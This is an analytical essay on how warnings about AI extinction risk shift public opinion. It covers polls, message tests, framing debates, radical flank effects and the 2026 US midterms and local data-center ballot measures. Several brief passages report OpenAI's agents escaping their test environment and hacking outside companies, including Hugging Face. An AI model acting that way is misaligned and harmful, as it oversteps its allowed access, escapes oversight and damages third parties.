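In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If the 28 who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time. Many of those who lowered their estimate had also described the argument for danger as fairly compelling.

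AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments and polled 500 people. This time 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 points. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time.

AI Impacts listed no replies to the counterarguments in the first poll. At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection as Kestin raised it, and estimates rose. This difference may explain why objections seem to have had opposite effects in the two studies, though the audiences were also very different. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would show whether people weigh the reasons or agree with whichever side comes last.

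Another result suggests that many participants did not weigh the reasons closely. AI Impacts included a control argument, which it introduced as a reason AI might threaten humanity but whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It ranked lower for raising risk estimates, but still above two of the real arguments. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

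With about 45 people per argument, the exact ranking means little. People gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they typed a number or used a slider, perhaps because buttons marked "<1%" and "1-5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because they couldn't set it to the same position twice.

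This is a problem for studies that count only the people who moved up. The Observatory classed participants as more aware if they named AI as a threat for the first time or ranked it higher after seeing a news item, and classed everyone else as unaffected. By that method, AI Impacts' main poll would show that 20 percent of people became more worried but omit the 15 percent who became less worried. An average change, such as the Observatory's rise of 6.8 points, avoids this problem because decreases offset increases.

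### Demand effects

Demand effects are especially likely when a study asks the same question before and after a warning, because participants can guess that the second question is meant to measure the warning's effect. This can change their answers even if they don't lie. A person who is unsure whether the chance of extinction is 5 or 20 percent may choose the higher number after reading an article that someone evidently thought important.

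If a few people raise their answers to be helpful, they can account for much of a small average increase. If one person in ten raises an answer by one point on a five-point scale, the average rises by 0.1, more than a third of the increase Hoes and Gilardi found. If one in ten adds 20 percentage points to their p(doom), the average rises by 2 points, more than the whole change in AI Impacts' main poll.

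A control group removes some errors, such as the effect of answering the same question twice, but not the error that comes from participants guessing what the study is about. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who had read five headlines about catastrophe could guess the subject more easily than people who had read nothing. A better comparison would be with the participants who read about present harms, since they had also seen alarming headlines about AI.

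Some evidence suggests that participants aren't just giving the answers they think are wanted. In AI Impacts' main poll, 15 percent lowered their estimate after reading an argument meant to raise it. At Harvard, the least familiar attendees moved much more than the most familiar, although all of them attended the same event and could guess what the speaker hoped for. Newcomers may still be more willing to defer to a speaker, so the Harvard result doesn't settle the question.

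The best way to reduce demand effects is to ask the final questions in a setting that seems unrelated to the warning. In 2023, one group of researchers hired more than 1,500 American workers on an online labor platform to sort expert comments about AI's benefits, AI's harms or the fashion industry. Several days later, the workers received a survey that appeared to come from a different employer.

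The comments about AI still affected how much the workers supported using algorithms in government decisions, such as who gets parole, even among people whose earlier views conflicted with the comments. The survey had no questions about extinction, but the experiment shows that information about AI can change opinions for at least several days, even when people have little reason to connect the survey with what they read.

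### How large are the effects?

Because the studies used different scales, the table gives each change as a share of the scale's range, which is 4 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Study | What people saw | Change | Share of scale | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | +0.25 to +0.28 (1–5) | 6–7% | Yes |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | +0.31 (1–10) | 3% | Yes |
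| AI Impacts | One argument | +1.3 points (0–100%) | 1% | Music argument only |
| Georgiadis | One article or video | +6.8 points (0–100%) | 7% | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One news item | +0.7 to +1.5 (0–10) | 7–15% | No |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour at Harvard | +6.4 points (0–100%) | 6% | No |

The scales measure different things, including capability, probability and concern, so small differences between rows mean little. Effects seem smaller in studies with stronger designs, though Hoes and Gilardi's result on the five-point scale is about as large as some results from studies without a control group.

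An hour with a leading advocate also raised people's worry no more than five headlines did. The Harvard audience may have had less room to become more worried, since nearly half of it had already heard a great deal about the subject or claimed expert knowledge. Reading or hearing almost anything alarming about AI may also produce much of the effect, with the quality of the argument adding less than its author hopes.

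The average change can hide large changes in a few people. At Harvard, 61 percent of attendees did not change their answers, but the share who put the risk at 40 percent or higher rose from 57 to 65 percent. Those few large changes matter more than the average for a campaign that needs a small number of very worried people, while a politician who wants to know whether most voters have changed their minds would care more about the 61 percent.

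### Does the worry last?

The extinction experiments all measured the change in the same session or at the end of the same event. Georgiadis did not investigate how long the change lasted, but cites earlier research on other subjects in which effects like this shrank by about half. If that holds for AI, the Observatory's average rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4.

Some of the immediate rise in worry may not reflect a change of belief. In Zaller's model, people who have just read about extinction answer a survey with extinction in mind. By the next day, they may be thinking about work and grocery prices instead, and they would give their old answer again without having rejected the argument.

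How quickly the effect fades also determines whether repeated warnings add up. Suppose each warning raises a person's estimate by *e* points, and a share *r* of any rise remains by the time the next warning arrives. After *n* warnings, the total rise is:

e × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If each weekly warning raises concern by *e* points and a fraction *r* of the rise remains a week later, the total rise approaches *e* / (1 − *r*) as warnings accumulate. If each warning adds 2 points and half of the rise fades each week, the total never exceeds 4 points. If only a tenth fades each week, it approaches 20 points. A single-session experiment measures *e* but not *r*, so it can't show whether a campaign of repeated warnings would change opinion slightly or greatly.

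Outside an experiment, people also hear reassurance. A voter who watches a video about superintelligence may later hear President Trump call the danger a hoax, and then use a chatbot to help with the children's homework. In the simple model above, matching each warning with an equally strong reassuring message would eventually cancel most of the rise in worry. AI Impacts' first poll suggests that reassurance can even have a stronger effect than the warning when it comes last.

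The Observatory's surveys allow a rough comparison of an experiment with ordinary life. In December 2022, 6.9 percent of participants named AI when asked, before seeing any news item, for three events that could cause human extinction. By April 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous and the pause letter had made headlines, 12.3 percent of a new group did, a rise of about 5 points in four months. In the April experiment, a single news item led about 30 to 52 percent of participants to name AI or rank it higher. People need much less conviction to name AI a minute after reading about it than to think of it unprompted.

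National polls suggest the same. Concern about extinction in YouGov's series was slightly lower in June 2025 than in April 2023, despite two years of warnings in the news. If every exposure had a lasting effect of 6 or 7 points, concern should have risen substantially, unless few people noticed the warnings or reassuring messages offset their effect.

People in experiments also read things they would normally skip. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and tested their understanding of the articles, whereas most people who see a headline about extinction scroll past it. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of getting the whole public to pay attention, which no campaign can do.

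The effect also depends on when people hear the arguments. More than nine in ten of the Observatory's first participants did not think of AI as a threat to human survival until someone raised it. By the fall of 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents, far fewer Americans were hearing the claim for the first time. If the arguments affect newcomers most, as they did at Harvard, the same article would probably have less effect now than it did in 2022.

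## Which warnings move people to act?

Campaigners who want to reduce the risk of extinction from AI disagree about whether to mention it first. Some want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone, because they believe it and think listeners respond well to candor. Others want to start with harms people already feel, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children, and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce the larger danger. Both camps want people to sign petitions, call legislators or join marches, so evidence that a message makes people slightly more worried doesn't settle the argument.

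### The Seismic test

The most detailed American evidence for starting with everyday harms comes from a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

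The study used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, selected at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They therefore had to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time can call them all important. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or next to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

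### What a forced ranking can show

Respondents choose one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message in every question, so some messages can score high only if others score low, and one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Suppose messages about jobs would lead 30 percent of people to sign a petition and messages about extinction would lead 25 percent. The ranking could look the same if the figures were 3 percent and 2.5 percent. Only a control group could show whether either message has any effect.

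Divisive messages also score lower with this method. A message that 20 percent of respondents pick as the most compelling and 50 percent pick as the least compelling scores far below one that nobody picks as either. A candidate who needs a majority should probably avoid the divisive message, but a group trying to recruit a few thousand committed volunteers might prefer it.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so sampling error is a smaller problem than the choice of messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. The other two averaged about zero. The result for existential risk also rests on only three messages, and other messages might have done better, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

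The researchers were not neutral, because they were looking for a way to mobilize people and already doubted that talk of extinction would do it, though they describe their method and its limits openly. Two worked for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The fieldwork took place nine months before OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies and almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so it can't show how Americans would rank the same messages now.

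### Why might extinction do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves by dismissing them. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI self-improvement feels unrealistic to them. The third is that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

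They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI, and their own results fit some of them better than others. If people shut out talk of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly, but those messages ranked in the middle. Focus group participants kept returning to two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots, so death did not put them off when they could picture a particular child.

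Lack of personal reference is a better explanation. It also helps explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, reached a large audience with a story about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, extinction from AI should become easier to talk about as people see more examples of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes.

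### From stated willingness to action

Respondents in the Seismic test only had to say which message would move them. People often overestimate what they will do, and persuading someone is different from getting them to act. In experiments on AI persuasion, researchers increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points but found no sign that the effects on attitudes and behavior were correlated.

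A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, describes a randomized study of 3,467 adults that the research group Social Change Lab ran that March. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The post doesn't break the signatures down by harm, so it is unclear whether environmental messages produced more of them than extinction messages did.

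Warnings about extinction came last in both countries, so the result is less likely to be due to a few badly written American messages. Warnings about jobs did much worse in Britain, where the researchers found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, which suggests why worry about jobs might not lead to action.

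The LessWrong post also compares what campaigns have achieved. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a London march that PauseAI, a group campaigning on extinction risk, called its biggest protest yet. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes less effort than marching. The townspeople also had a goal they could achieve, and they could vote out the officials making the decision. No local council can prevent superintelligence, so people who fear it may stay home because they see nothing useful to do.

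PauseAI argues that the lack of a constituency is a reason to build one. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support.

The case for starting with everyday harms also depends on which policies the public pressure leads to. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbot suicides will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help with catastrophic risks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites the climate movement as a precedent because it made a global danger tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns could also stop at parental controls or warning labels. A legislator can satisfy parents with an age limit on chatbots without doing anything about the race to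 superintelligence.

### The case for plain speech

Nate Soares made the opposite case in 2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners will find the belief that AI could kill everyone embarrassing if the speaker treats it that way, and are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. Speakers can also point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern.

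Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. But they were trying not to alarm the politician, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official's own worries, they replied, were "much bigger than that" and included superintelligence wiping humanity out, in a process that could begin within three years.

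Soares applies the same reasoning to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. One of its drafters thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too mild to convey the danger, so politicians such as Ted Cruz saw only an attempt to burden an ordinary industry. He asks why its drafters proposed annual safety reports if they believed everyone might die. He admits that the bill's failure fits both views.

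Soares also cites as evidence the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. The replies show that blunt warnings can impress influential readers, but they also suggest that politicians in 2025 still expected to be penalized for endorsing such warnings. They provide little evidence about what ordinary voters would do.

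In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares calls the statement "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" courageous if the speaker believes it. He considers it cowardly for someone who thinks the danger is large to say that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention. This argument can also backfire, since people have learned to ignore appeals based on tiny chances of enormous harm.

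Another safety researcher agreed that people should state their concerns plainly but objected to treating them as obvious, because listeners who find a claim surprising may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid. The researcher also read the dinner anecdote as evidence about which beliefs people will accept, not about how to express them.

Tone can also weaken a plain statement. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains that Evan Hubinger announced a greater than 10 percent chance of human extinction as if it were a fun fact. He also criticizes a long post in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of a catastrophe within a year at perhaps 20 percent, because he thinks the estimate got lost among dry qualifications. Listeners may reasonably doubt that someone believes their own warning if they give it without urgency.

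### What canvassers heard

*A case for courage* mostly concerns conversations with elites. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is a 2026 post about talking to voters, written by a volunteer for New York congressional candidate Alex Bores. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020, including about five recent shifts for Bores. About 90 percent of the voters they spoke with had a full conversation about AI, which the volunteer had never seen with any other issue. Four to eight conversations an hour seemed persuasive to the volunteer, who did not check how anyone voted.

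The post supports plain speech less than its title suggests. The volunteer told voters that "we could lose control over it" and that the companies didn't understand how their own systems worked, but avoided saying that everyone would die soon because they expected that to demotivate people. A commenter doubted that these voters were thinking about extinction. The commenter argued that most people already feel that employers, governments and large companies control AI and that they themselves don't, so "loss of control" may mean something different to them. The volunteer answered that people in an alliance can support the same safety rules without agreeing on the worst outcome.

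The volunteer was also talking to people who had stopped to read a campaign flyer, in a district with many college graduates. Campaigners could test the wording by randomly assigning scripts that mention either loss of control or extinction, then comparing donations, volunteer sign-ups or turnout.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

Campaigners who want to speak plainly also need to know what listeners object to. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines reactions to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023. In an earlier survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31.2 percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme. The last column converts the results into shares of the whole sample.

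| Objection | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

Only about 7 percent of the sample both disagreed with the statement and wrote that AI would not cause extinction. More may have thought so, since the researchers counted only what people chose to mention. But many objectors were disputing the danger's salience, meaning how it ranked against other dangers.

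The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war drew many of these objections. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. The comparison was probably meant to convey seriousness, but it made it easy for readers to rank AI against dangers they already knew. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to say other priorities mattered more (43.3 percent versus 27.8 percent).

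Rethink Priorities did not test a version without the comparison, so dropping it might not have won anyone over. Some people may have rejected the comparison and still wanted action on AI. An experiment could give half of a sample the full sentence and the other half only the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The objection that AI was not a threat yet was based on the technology of 2023. One person pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Many thought AI's weakness at the time was reason enough not to worry, without asking how long it would last or how long preparations would take. Campaigners can answer that objection with evidence that AI has become more capable, but such evidence doesn't show that extinction matters more than climate change.

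### Using a real incident

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggested a way to combine the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. The researchers began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and finally to regulation.

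In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. They no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible fear-mongering.

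The result fits the explanation that people need something concrete to refer to. It also suggests that a famous person's warning can be a weak elite cue, at least when conservatives hear it from technology executives. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. In the August version, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying that AI made people dumber. Focus groups are also small, so the hacking story needs a larger randomized test.

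Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants only those rules may therefore not need to mention extinction. A campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence will find it harder to avoid the subject, because lost jobs and high electricity bills don't justify such a ban by themselves.

### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

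Some campaigners think the movement needs both approaches, because blunt demands for a ban will make modest safety rules look reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on its moderate ones. The effect can be positive, if the moderates look better by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

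Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's goals and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, its goal was either moderate (phasing out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years) or radical (ending all fossil fuel use within a year). Its tactics were also either moderate (peaceful marches and teach-ins) or radical (damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars). The other experiment used a similar design for animal rights.

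The table gives average support for the moderate group. The figures for goals are simple averages across the two kinds of tactics.

| Movement | First group's tactics moderate | First group's tactics radical | First group's goals moderate | First group's goals radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 | 5.11 | 5.15 |
| Climate | 69.3 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |

In both of Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group, but radical goals made no significant difference. The increase from radical tactics was about 0.14 standard deviations each time, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. Radical tactics and radical goals each reduced support for the group that adopted them. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that the radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

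Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* describes research on Just Stop Oil, a British group known for disruptive climate protests. Among people who already identified strongly with environmental campaigning, support for climate policies rose with awareness of the group.

These results offer little support for the idea that extreme demands about AI make moderate ones look better. The best-known radicals on AI pursue radical goals through conventional tactics. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a worldwide halt in books and interviews, and Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, introduced a bill. In the experiments, goals as ambitious as these barely changed support for the moderate group, which should also reassure moderates who fear that Yudkowsky's demands will discredit them.

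But moderates face less favorable conditions in AI politics than in the experiments. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues say may have sharpened the contrast, and no opponent tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. In 2023, Richards and colleagues did something close to this by using Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes to argue against everyone who worried about extinction.

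In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expects such attacks to work. Protest groups and policy organizations in AI safety often share funders, and most people know too little about the field to tell them apart. He also worries that officials will dismiss genuine public concern as manufactured if they learn that donors paid to organize it. His fears are plausible, but he was writing in 2025, before much of the public backlash. Opponents would have found it harder to portray the concern as the work of a few donors after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow development.

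### The charge of fear-mongering

Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings frighten people with something that won't happen. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI has real risks and already does harm, but argues that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his account of what people inside the companies think, but objected that journalists too rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know from what he was guessing.

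In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) explains that he also wants to keep AI safety apart from AI doom. His essay followed an exchange of open letters with the blogger Scott Alexander, who called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

On the left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) repeat the charge that the warnings are marketing. Others on the left disagree. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) cites the recent reports of AI's destructive power as reason both to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

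The accusation can mean that a warning is wrong or that it is dishonest. Showing that a sincere warning is wrong requires evidence about AI, such as how well researchers can control more capable systems. Calling it frightening is not enough, since an accurate warning about a deadly danger would also frighten people. Speakers are less likely to mislead people if they give a probability and a time frame and say how much other experts disagree. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade is alarming, but listeners can also learn from it that he thinks humanity will probably survive that decade.

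Campaigners who begin with everyday harms also face an accusation of dishonesty. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a large British study of alarming messages about AI. The letter predicts a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment now that the extinction message has largely failed. Soares, on the other side of the debate, worries that listeners can tell when someone is hiding their real reason. A campaigner who fears extinction can honestly talk about jobs if they also care about jobs, but one who chose the subject only because it tested well will have trouble explaining that choice to a reporter.

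## Did fear of AI decide votes in 2026?

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of Congress and voters in dozens of communities rejected data centers. Fear of AI contributed to the Democratic victory only if it led to issue voting, which means choosing a candidate for their position on a particular issue. According to *The American Voter* (Campbell et al., 1960), a classic study of US elections, issue voting requires voters to know of the issue, care about it, and see a difference between the candidates or parties on it.

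In the summer of 2026, 76 percent of Americans had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026). But to vote on an issue, people also need to know where the candidates stand, and voters were much more likely to know the candidates' positions on a data center planned for their town than on superintelligence.

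### Believing it without ranking it

In The Argument's early-summer poll, 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high.

People who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to rank it among their top two priorities. About 27 percent of respondents expected extinction, and about 2 percent both expected it and ranked AI in their top two. So roughly 7 percent of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 of the remaining 73 percent). The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be a little wider or close to zero.

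Similarly, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance in January 2026, although AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The firm works mainly for Democrats.

One reason for the gap is that the danger still seems far off. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, argues that it stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. In his poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already had the most contact with AI, which is weak evidence that exposure matters.

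Many people also express worry without much conviction. In a March 2026 Blue Rose survey, 56 percent of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52 percent were concerned about such a job loss for any reason, including AI. Some were therefore probably reacting to the mention of AI, much as YouGov's respondents had reacted to the mention of nuclear weapons.

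A feeling of powerlessness could have the same effect. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, found that voters were less angry about any one use of AI than about a world "spinning faster and less and less in their control," as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Someone who fears superintelligence but thinks no member of Congress can stop it has little reason to base a congressional vote on that fear.

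### How one electorate gave such different answers

In surveys from October and November, the share of voters moved by AI or data centers ranged from 1 to 57 percent. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) report several of the pre-election figures. Most of the others come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), an analysis by a pollster who tracked every local data center measure on the ballot.

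| Survey | What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | A crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% | Lundry |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | AI is among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | EconoTimes |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Data center construction is extremely important to their vote | 30% | EconoTimes |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% | Lundry |
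| NBC News exit poll | A crucial factor | 23% | Lundry |
| NBC News, October | Data centers are the country's most important issue | 3% | Reason |
| TrueDot, October 29 | Data centers are the most important issue in their vote | 3% | Lundry |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

The high figures come from questions that let people rate each issue separately. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran, 73 percent immigration enforcement, and 56 percent AI and data centers. These add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major.

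The low figures come from questions that allow only one answer, so a voter who cares most about grocery prices and almost as much about data centers isn't counted in the data center total. So the same voter can call data centers a major factor, leave AI out when Cygnal asks what drove their vote, and vote for a local data center ban.

An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how much the wording of the question matters. TrueDot asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but the 24-point gap is still good evidence that people are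 more likely to report an influence when the question assumes there was one. If the exit poll's 56 percent shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 32 percent.

The exit polls got fairly similar results on similar questions. NBC's 23 percent for "crucial" is close to the 1 in 4 in the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). When the AP asked for the most important issue facing the country, about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

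CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. CBS and NBC both reported that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community. The networks have traditionally shared an exit poll, so both figures may come from the same survey.

### A factor is not a changed vote

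Even an issue that a voter calls "crucial" may not have changed their vote. A lifelong Democrat who calls data centers crucial would probably have voted for the Democrat anyway. CBS News says that opposition to data centers benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents backed them. But Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers, so most opponents would have backed Democratic candidates even if the issue had changed no votes.

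Data center opponents could vote more Democratic than the whole electorate even if data centers influenced no votes, because Democrats are more likely to be opponents. Lundry reports that 87 percent of Democrats, 62 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of independents in the CBS exit poll opposed a local data center. If 36 percent of voters were Democrats, 34 percent Republicans and 30 percent independents, 76 percent of all voters would be opponents, which matches the real total. If, with this mix, 95 percent of Democrats, 5 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of independents voted Democratic regardless of their views on data centers, Democrats would win 54 percent of all voters but 59 percent of data center opponents.

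The Republican voters are more informative, because their view of data centers gave them a reason to vote against their party. Most of them opposed a data center in their area, but CBS News found that they still voted predominantly for Republicans. In March, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) had suggested in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* that local opposition might grow into a national movement that could divide Trump's coalition. The opposition grew, but it does not seem to have turned many Republicans away from their party in November.

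A small number of voters can still matter, because if 1 percent of all voters switch from one party to the other, the margin moves by 2 points. Cygnal's 1 percent could have decided a very close race, but only if nearly all of them would otherwise have voted for the other side. Some of them were presumably thinking of jobs, children or data centers rather than extinction.

### The local ballot measures

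Local ballot measures let voters act on one issue without voting against their party. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 such votes on November 3. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

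Lundry's broader count covered 47 measures in ten states. Opponents won 46 of them and took about 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters voted to overturn the council's four decisions to rezone land for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

These votes are much better evidence of what people will do than a poll, but they come from unusual places. Ohio alone had 21 of the 47 measures. Residents of Wilmington had to collect signatures to force a vote, so some of them probably already objected to the project. Towns without a proposed data center, or with one that most people accepted, had little reason to hold a vote.

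The wording of the question mattered here too. Opponents averaged 81 percent when a measure asked whether residents wanted data centers and 79 percent when it concerned a specific project. They averaged only 51 percent on five procedural measures, such as adopting zoning, that did not mention data centers.

In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters cited by Lundry, 40 percent opposed data centers nationally, 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. So at least 25 percent of voters opposed a data center in their town but did not oppose data centers nationally. Their objection must depend largely on location, whereas a person whose main fear is superintelligence should dislike an AI data center two states away about as much as one down the road.

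### Electricity bills, water or AI?

When pollsters ask opponents of AI data centers for their reasons, they usually mention AI itself less often than local costs and the environment. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which people answered in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About one in five mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other economic costs. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself.

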